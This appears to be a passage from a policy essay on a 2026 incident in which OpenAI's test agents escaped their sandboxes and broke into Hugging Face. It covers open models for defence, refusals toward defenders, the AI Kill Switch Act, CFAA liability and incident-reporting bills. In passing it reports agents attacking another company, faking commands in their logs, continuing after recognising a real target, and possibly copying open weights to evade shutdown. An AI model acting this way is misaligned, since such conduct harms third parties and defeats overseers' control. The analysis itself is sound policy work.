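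The order of events also makes it less likely that GLM 5.2 helped contain the intrusion. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says it recovered the agents' logs while it was already working to stop the intrusion, so GLM 5.2 could not have decoded them before then. According to noze, the agents' last recorded action came after the security team had cut their network access. The analysis may have overlapped with the end of the defence. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models", which could mean that it used the models for both. But there is no good evidence that GLM 5.2 stopped the agents. Delangue told CBS News that his company had defended itself with an open model, but he was mostly describing an investigation.

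He also said that Hugging Face had used Nvidia's version, which "made Chinese model better". He is probably right about the version. noze, drawing on the full timeline, gives the exact name of a copy that Nvidia published on June 25, although Hugging Face's disclosure and the summary of its timeline both name Z.ai's original. Calling the copy "better" is generous, since NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a compressed copy that needs less memory and states that Nvidia did no training of its own. On five tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills, it scored within one point of the version Nvidia compared it with, sometimes above and sometimes below.

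Nvidia's compression made the model cheaper to run, but it probably would not have removed any flaw left by Z.ai's training. Hugging Face kept its data private by running the model on its own machines, which it could also have done with the original.

### Refusals and vetted access

GLM 5.2 did not refuse the work, and it let Hugging Face keep the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside its own systems. The provider of a closed model can fix the refusals by relaxing its guardrails for defenders it has vetted. Privacy is harder to match, because users normally have to send their data to the provider. This mattered in July because Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, and using a closed model could have meant sending its evidence to the company responsible.

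Other defenders had met the same refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to help its author's team with security work. One request was for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

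In May, CyberScoop described an OpenAI programme that gave vetted professionals a model for tasks including malware analysis. The programme existed before the breach, but Hugging Face joined only afterwards, so it did not help the company when it was needed. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, therefore goes too far when she says, in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails.

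Both companies have since widened these routes. On August 10 OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen requests for signs of hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists incident response among Daybreak Blue's uses. The model can still refuse because of its training. On an internal test of requests such as bypassing a login or building an exploit chain, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests under the normal filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers under a stricter tier, complied with 95%.

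Those figures are of little use for judging a case like Hugging Face's, because the models were tested on building attacks, and an incident responder mostly needs a model to read one. Such a responder may need only to have the filters removed, but OpenAI gave no refusal rate for reading attack logs.

ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic gave defenders more access to Mythos 5 through security companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three-tier system it has used since October 6. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply as well as organisations. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data and warns that approved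 users may still get some refusals. Defense Access covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but does not list Fable, one of the two models that noze says refused Hugging Face.

Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so a company that applied when it noticed an intruder could get its answer as the attack was ending. The approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. An outside forensics firm, like the ones Hugging Face called in, needs a further approval to work for clients, and getting it takes about another week. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman advises companies to arrange access before they need it. He is OpenAI's president and is recommending its product, but Hugging Face gives much the same advice about open models, and a security team could easily follow both.

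Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw approval, and the government can intervene, as it did in June. A shutdown order could cut off incident responders too, perhaps during the emergency that prompted it. The Next Web argues that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. The risk of losing access is the best reason for a defender to keep a downloaded model ready, even one somewhat weaker than the closed models it normally uses.

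### Attackers can use them too

An attacker can download GLM 5.2 as easily as a hospital can. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies that favour open models, concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that defenders need comparable models because attackers already use advanced AI.

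Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website. He accepted that open models expand access and strengthen competition, but saw no reason to assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if all went well.

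A closed provider can also watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and other harm. The company cut them off and shared what it learned with the authorities. Such reports can include only the misuse that the provider notices. But the developer of an open model cannot see what someone does with a downloaded copy or cut off that person's access to it.

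Delangue told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that "defenders need the same capabilities". The July breach is an odd example of that need, because the two sides never had equal models. Most of the attacking agents ran on a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could download. Hugging Face analysed their work with a model that, by press accounts, was about as good as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI release. That was enough, presumably because it is easier to understand an attack from its logs than to carry one out. Hugging Face needed a reasonably capable model that would do the work, but it could be weaker than the attackers' model.

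OpenAI and Anthropic want defenders to be ahead of attackers, not just even with them. Brockman writes that earlier in the year OpenAI began restricting its models' hacking abilities to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model in August after tests showed it had critical hacking abilities. If defenders get the best tools first, they can repair flaws before attackers find them.

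The plan has a time limit, though. Brockman estimates that open models' hacking abilities are only a few months behind those of the best closed ones. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one widely used operating system's kernel, but developers still have to write the fixes and users have to install them, and a few months may not be long enough.

A head start also helps only the defenders who receive it. Delangue told Forlini that open models are the fastest way to equip everyone, "not just the biggest companies". He has a point about approvals, but capable open models aren't cheap to run. Nvidia's sample instructions for its compressed version of GLM 5.2 run the model on eight data-centre chips. A small business could pay another company to run it, but would again be sending its data to someone else and would lose much of the privacy that Hugging Face valued.

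Nobody in this argument has measured whether open models help attackers or defenders more. OpenAI's statement on the breach includes a chart from the UK AI Security Institute comparing open and closed models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model attempts a long attack. Such tests can show how far open models lag as attackers, but not how many intrusions they help companies catch or how many attackers would have failed without them. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question, but a laboratory test would have the same limitation because the answer depends on how quickly real organisations adopt the tools.

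The question is mostly settled for models that are already public. Attackers have GLM 5.2 and will keep it, so discouraging defenders from using it would only hurt the defenders. The remaining disagreement is about the next release. Delangue's case for publishing is plausible in software, where a company can sometimes install a fix within hours. It is much weaker in biology, where his experience in July isn't relevant.

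### What the bill would mean for open models

The AI Kill Switch Act does not exempt open models. Its effect depends on who runs the model and how much they earn from it.

Suppose a cloud company earns $600 million a year by selling access to an open model that took $150 million of computing power to develop. The company would meet both of the draft's thresholds, even though another company trained the model. DHS could order it to stop, and the order would work on the company's own servers. But customers could then download the same model or move to a smaller host that earned too little to be covered, so DHS could not give it orders.

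A hospital that runs a downloaded copy of an open model for its own staff is outside the bill, because it doesn't sell access to the model. A shutdown order against the cloud company would not interrupt the hospital's work, which is an advantage over renting a closed model. But if the model had a dangerous flaw, nobody could switch off all the copies at once. The developer could publish a corrected version, but it might not know the hospital had the old one and could not make the hospital replace it.

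Hugging Face mainly stores models for others to download, and storing a model's weights is probably not "operating" it in the draft's sense. Its revenue, a little over $100 million a year at last count, is also far too low for the bill to cover it. DHS could not use the bill to make Hugging Face take a model down, and a takedown would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Nvidia's ownership would probably not change this by itself, because money from selling chips is not revenue from a covered model.

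The bill could be harder on a large company that both sells models and publishes some of them. Every covered company must be technically able to shut down its covered technology. A company could still publish a model's weights if it only had to stop the model on its own servers. But no company could stop every copy of a published model, so requiring that would effectively ban large open releases by covered companies. Lieu has said that the bill would not affect open models, so he probably intends the narrower requirement. The draft does not specify which one applies, and a cautious company might keep its weights private until DHS clarified this.

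DHS could address open models through CISA, which would have to consider how companies make weights available each time it revised the bill's coverage. It could exclude open models on the ground that no switch can shut them down. It could also lower the revenue threshold to cover more of the companies that host them, but even a very low threshold would not cover a developer that gave its weights away and sold nothing.

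A shutdown order would be least effective against an agent that ran on an open model and had escaped its operator's control. The draft lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights among its examples of a loss of control. But an open model's weights are already public, so an agent could download them and start another copy on a rented server without breaking into anything. DHS might then have no covered company to send an order to.

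*License to Kill* (Dawson, 2026) raises the further worry that a kill switch could let one country turn off systems another depends on. Foreign governments and companies could protect themselves by keeping open models of their own. A strong American shutdown power might therefore push some customers towards models the United States can't control, many of them Chinese.

### The open letter and the White House framework

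When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Washington was already arguing about open models because of China. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* cites July 20 reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions if they were, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026).

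People who thought American guardrails were too strict used Hugging Face's experience to support their case. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face had been more careful, writing in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

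Jensen Huang shared the open letter on July 24, in what Lichtenberg (2026) reports was his first post on X. Twenty-five companies signed it at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of them sold access to a leading closed model, so a rule against open models would have hurt them more than their rivals. OpenAI and Google signed within days, which weakened that criticism. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2 and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. Modal also signed. The July agents had used an application belonging to one of its customers as their base.

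Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign. Like the signatories, though, Amodei opposed a ban. He argued in his reply that it would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing to stop criminals.

The letter asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It doesn't ask any company to publish a model, which made it easy for OpenAI and Google to sign. It doesn't mention a shutdown power, although the letter came out a day after the bill.

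Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so a dangerous one has to be stopped before then. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for the weaker models that startups and universities tend to build. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks that may be possible, at least for biological weapons.

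According to Dawson, reports emerged on August 3 that the White House was developing a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and on August 12 that it planned to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. She calls the American approach largely toothless because companies can decline to take part. That weakness matters more for open models because a developer can't withdraw an untested one that proves dangerous after release, as it could a closed model. Z.ai and Moonshot also have less reason than an American company to volunteer.

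The term "frontier-level" could also leave a gap. If it means as capable as the best closed models at the time, an open model that stays a few months behind would never qualify, however dangerous it was. GLM 5.2 might not have qualified in June. A fixed level of hacking or biological ability would avoid this problem, because the tests would apply to an open model as soon as it reached that level, whatever closed models could do by then.

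## Legal consequences and mandatory disclosure as alternatives

Delangue's other two remedies, legal accountability and mandatory disclosure, would apply to whoever runs an AI agent, whether its model is open or closed. Neither requires an official to step in during an attack. But legislators wrote hacking laws with human hackers in mind, and they have barely begun to legislate on disclosure.

### Whether OpenAI committed a crime

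The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtain information from it. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected. If an OpenAI employee had used stolen passwords to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, prosecutors would have had an easy case. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* reaches much the same conclusion based on OpenAI's own account.

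No employee did this, though, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandboxes. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the models were seeking access on purpose, "and that's what the statute cares about". But a model cannot be a defendant, and a company's criminal intent normally comes from its staff, so a court would have to treat the agents' purpose as OpenAI's own. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

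Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest relying on recklessness instead. One CFAA provision covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could qualify. But the provision still requires the access that leads to the damage to be intentional, so a prosecutor would face the same problem as before.

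Older cases offer limited guidance on the July breach because they involved deliberate acts, whereas OpenAI had not planned for its agents to enter Hugging Face. Schneier asks why the government hasn't charged OpenAI, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's machines, and it copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction for releasing it. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that the company sent deliberately but that caused unintended damage.

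A stronger case would start from what OpenAI knew. Alston & Bird advises in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) that intent is hardest to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. OpenAI had removed the guardrails, and its staff let the test continue after the June alarm. The blogger seldo adds, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote, had reported in May that agents looked for flaws beyond the one they were assigned. In that study, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. OpenAI should therefore have expected some misbehaviour, though attacking the wrong flaw in a test target is very different from attacking another company.

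Foreseeing a risk is also different from intending the result. Courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. The staff who answered the June alarm investigated it but misjudged what they found, which looks more like carelessness. Even if the doctrine applied, it would establish only knowledge, while the CFAA's main offence requires intentional access.

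The CFAA therefore gives a company a strong reason to stop its agents once it knows they are inside someone else's system, because leaving them there would look intentional. It gives the company much less reason to find out whether they are there. This gap is hard to reconcile with Delangue's later view that existing laws are probably sufficient. Mishcon de Reya, writing about Britain's 1990 hacking law, raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm.

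A ruling on August 4 could widen the gap for commercial products. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. The court also urged caution about extending an anti-hacking law to new technologies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

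The decision would probably not protect OpenAI, which had no customer it could hold responsible in July. OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tasks and ran them on its own computers. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that the outcome of such cases may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's server. But if a customer asks an agent to book a flight and it breaks into the airline's computers instead, the developer can say the customer accessed them, and the customer can say nobody intended the break-in. The CFAA might not hold either responsible.

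### The FBI and the $100 million request

Hugging Face had reported the attack to the authorities, but Delangue didn't say what the FBI was doing about it when Brennan asked him on CBS. The bureau had declined to comment on July 23 (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). A Hungarian newspaper reported an FBI investigation in a headline four days later, but the Justice Department does not appear to have announced any charges since.

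Trump's executive order of June 2 told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors still have to prove intent.

Delangue chose not to sue either. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that on July 28 he asked OpenAI for the complete traces of the attack and "$100 million worth of computing power", which he wanted developers and researchers to use to build new security tools. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* describes the computing power as a kind of compensation, meant to strengthen Hugging Face's own defences, but TechSpot's account fits better with his call for the whole field to learn from the attack.

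The request was worth about as much as Hugging Face earned in a year. A court would probably have awarded far less, because the agents opened only five customer datasets and the company's main losses would have been the cost of investigating and rebuilding. But a lawsuit, unlike the request, would have given Hugging Face the power to make OpenAI hand over evidence, including traces. Hugging Face could still sue, since the CFAA allows two years to bring a civil claim.

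OpenAI has since met the request only in part. It let Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders and gave about 1,300 traces to the independent investigators. These steps fall well short of publishing the traces and providing a $100 million fund for researchers.

A gift of computing power from OpenAI would also have done little to establish the accountability that Delangue called for on CBS five days later. Other companies would have learned that a victim might settle for such a gift, but they would not have learned what the law requires of them.

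### Civil claims against OpenAI

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the victim must still prove a violation, which includes proving intent. Negligence is an easier claim. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, plaintiffs would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) raises the possibility of intellectual-property claims over the private code and data that the agents downloaded.

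Hugging Face is not in court, but others have sued. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group is not seeking damages and claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff time and money to the hack. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

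The non-profit relies partly on AB 316, a California law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the "rogue AI" excuse that worried Delangue, but the group must still prove the rest of its case. It alleges a breach of California's anti-hacking law, which requires knowing access, and the Ninth Circuit read that law in Perplexity's favour too. A California court doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, but it may find the reasoning persuasive.

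The state's own lawsuit avoids much of this difficulty. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". On these claims, Bonta can argue that OpenAI ran dangerous tests and misled the public about them, without showing that it wanted to break into Hugging Face.

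*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. Anthropic, Meta and Google have had similar incidents. But because the problem is common, OpenAI could have foreseen it, so the reply may help Bonta's case as much as OpenAI's.

The size of any penalty is uncertain. California wants $2,500 for each violation, as well as an injunction and the surrender of profits. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of those as one violation, the fines would come to little more than $200,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The fines could be enormous if it instead counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

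### What an agent trace would show

Delangue wants traces because they could show whether a mistake was a human's, the system's or the AI's. Suppose an agent breaks into a real hospital's network during a security test. Its trace begins with the engineers' instructions. If the engineers entered the hospital's address by mistake, the error was human. If they named a fictional target and told the agent it had no internet access, but its first command reached the hospital anyway, someone set up the system wrongly. If the agent then wrote that the hospital seemed real and kept going, the model also made an error.

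These categories can overlap, as they did at Anthropic, where a misconfigured test put models online and one of them continued after recognising that its target was a real company. A trace is still useful because each error needs a different remedy. Better network controls would have kept the model offline but would not have changed how it behaved once it was online.

A trace covers only what happened during a run, so it would not show which behaviour training had rewarded or why staff dismissed an alarm. OpenAI's staff made some of their worst mistakes outside any agent's run, so disclosure would have to include alarms and staff decisions as well. Investigators would also need logs that the agents could not alter, since some of the July agents had faked commands in their traces.

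### What companies must disclose now

The Next Web compares Delangue's proposal to data-breach notification laws, which require companies to disclose leaks of personal records. Those laws generally apply to the organisation that held the records, so they can require the victim of an attack to tell its customers but don't require the company whose agents carried it out to tell anyone. The United States has no federal rule on reporting AI incidents.

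Some states have gone further. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having passed laws on AI oversight and transparency. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but is not due to take effect until January 2027.

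California also exempts the reports from public-records requests and publishes only anonymised annual summaries, so even a qualifying incident would not have led to the disclosure Delangue wants. In September, MIT Technology Review reported that gaps in state AI laws had left regulators relying on consumer-protection law and litigation, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Bonta's lawsuit, which relies on nuisance and unfair-competition law, is an example.

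### Moran's reporting bill

Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on June 25, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, companies would report breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to The Next Web. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

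"Breaches" is too narrow a description. The June 23 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. It differs from the reporting rule in the draft Kill Switch Act in several ways:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
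|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | DHS | Commerce Department |
| Deadline | 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident | 7 days after the developer knows of it or reasonably believes it happened; sooner if the danger is imminent or continuing |
| Behaviour during tests | Excluded | Excluded only if the test alone produced it, was designed to do so, and the behaviour doesn't suggest similar conduct in use |
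| Near misses | Not covered | Covered if only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm |
| Contents of report | Not specified | What happened, when the developer found out, suspected causes and security implications |
| Use of the report against the company | No restriction | Mostly barred |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $2 million a day | $2 million a day |

Moran's bill fits the July breach much better. ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking an assigned piece of software, not escaping, so the bill's test exclusion would probably not cover agents that left the sandbox and attacked another company. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20 and would have had to report it by July 27, eight days earlier than under the Kill Switch Act.

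The difference could have mattered more in the spring. If staff had recognised what they saw around May 26 as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, Commerce would have had a report by about June 2. The June 27 alarm would have led to one by July 4, a week before the break-in at Hugging Face. "Reasonably believes" is a harder standard to avoid than "becomes aware", though neither helps when staff don't understand what they are looking at. None of these duties would begin until Commerce had decided which developers and models to cover, and the draft allows it 180 days to do so.

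The FRONTIER Act would set an even shorter deadline of 72 hours, and three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Why the reports would be secret

The public would see little of what companies report under either Moran's bill or the Kill Switch Act. The draft Kill Switch Act exempts any nonpublic information a company submits from federal, state, local and tribal freedom-of-information laws, and Moran's draft does much the same. Journalists and security researchers therefore could not obtain a report by requesting it. Moran's draft would also require Commerce to protect sensitive information.

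The government would learn from these reports and might warn others. Delangue wants everyone to learn from them, including companies too small for an agency to think of warning. The Kill Switch Act's clause would not require a company to publish its own account or DHS to publish a summary, though it would not stop the company from doing so and does not clearly stop DHS.

There are good reasons to keep some of the material private. In July the agents got online through a flaw that nobody had yet fixed, and a trace published that week would have shown criminals how to exploit it. Traces can also contain working passwords, the victim's private data and details of a developer's training methods that competitors want. Companies may also report more candidly if they know that rivals and plaintiffs will not read their reports.

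Most of these reasons justify a delay or some deletions, not permanent secrecy. A flaw stops being dangerous to reveal once most users have installed the fix, and a company can cancel stolen passwords within hours. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, including specific lines of code, two weeks after it shut the agents out. Congress could require a public version of each report after, say, 90 days, and let the agency extend the deadline when a flaw is still unfixed. Trade secrets might need protection for longer, but a developer can usually describe what its agents did to someone else's computers without explaining how it trained them.

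### What OpenAI disclosed without a law

OpenAI's conduct after the breach is a fair test of voluntary disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions in July while the company promised a technical report "for everyone". A few days later, Forlini's headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), contrasted the two companies' accounts.

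The August reports were much better. Outsiders learned from them why the agents had attacked and which warnings OpenAI had missed, neither of which federal law had required the company to reveal. METR said that giving investigators the traces set "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI's 37 pages left out the prompt, any code, and even the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a conference earlier that month, as Forlini notes. The prompt matters most for Delangue's purpose, because without it outsiders cannot properly judge how much the engineers' instructions were to blame.

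Full traces would also let other researchers check the investigators' conclusions, which relied heavily on reading done by AI agents. Other developers could run their own monitoring software on the traces to see whether it would have caught the attack, which even an honest summary would not allow.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, accused OpenAI of withholding important details and opened an investigation, CyberScoop reported. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* adds that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about the restrictions on the independent investigators. Fifteen state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

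The more serious weakness is that OpenAI wrote its report about an attack that the victim had already made public. Stanciuc lists other cases, including intrusions at the software repository RubyGems and on Australian government websites, and reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California's complaint made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted documents, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

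These are a plaintiff's allegations, and some of the 80 cases may have been trivial. But outsiders can't tell, which is a good argument for Delangue's rule. Companies usually explain incidents that everyone knows about, so a legal duty is most useful for those that nobody else has noticed, as when two organisations learned from Anthropic that its models had broken in.

### Whether these measures can replace a shutdown power

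Penalties and disclosure apply after an attack, but they can prevent the next one. A developer that expects to be penalized for a break-in has a reason to install better monitoring, and disclosure can help developers avoid repeating another company's mistake.

These alternatives are least useful when a company knows about a danger but sincerely disagrees about how serious it is. If the company's AI agents are collecting a bank's passwords and it wants another week to fix the agents, the bank can sue later, but the passwords will already have been stolen. Damages are also a poor remedy for deaths, or for losses larger than the company could pay.

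Courts can stop dangerous conduct as well as punish it. Both California lawsuits ask for an injunction, though the non-profit sued 11 weeks after the break-in and the state more than four months after it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so if someone knows about the danger and has the right to sue. A rule requiring quick reporting would provide that knowledge, and Congress could give the Attorney General the right to seek an order. A court order would be slower than one from DHS, and a judge would have even less technical expertise than CISA, but it would keep the decision away from a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

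Delangue's proposals do not rule out a shutdown power, and Moran has sponsored a bill for each approach. The measures also depend on each other to some extent. DHS cannot order a company to stop an attack it hasn't heard about, and a report of an ongoing attack is of limited use if nobody can act on it.

Legal consequences and mandatory disclosure can also conflict. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that reported its model for hiding something from a monitor would give DHS grounds for a shutdown order, and nothing would stop DHS from using the report to seek penalties. The company's lawyers would therefore have a strong incentive to decide that the incident didn't have to be reported. Moran's draft addresses this by barring most uses of a report against the developer that submitted it. That makes honest reporting safer but weakens accountability, because a state attorney general could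 not build a case on the report. The draft leaves room for a compromise, however. Its protection for material created solely for the report would not cover the original traces, so a victim or a prosecutor could still demand those separately.

Under the Kill Switch Act, failing to report an incident would cost a company at most $2 million a day. A company that earns more than about $730 million a year from a model would lose more than $2 million in revenue each day the model was switched off. Nearly all the companies the bill covers could therefore find it cheaper to hide an incident than to report it and risk a full shutdown. Congress could change that by raising the penalty for failing to report, or by requiring DHS to try a narrower order first when a company has reported promptly.
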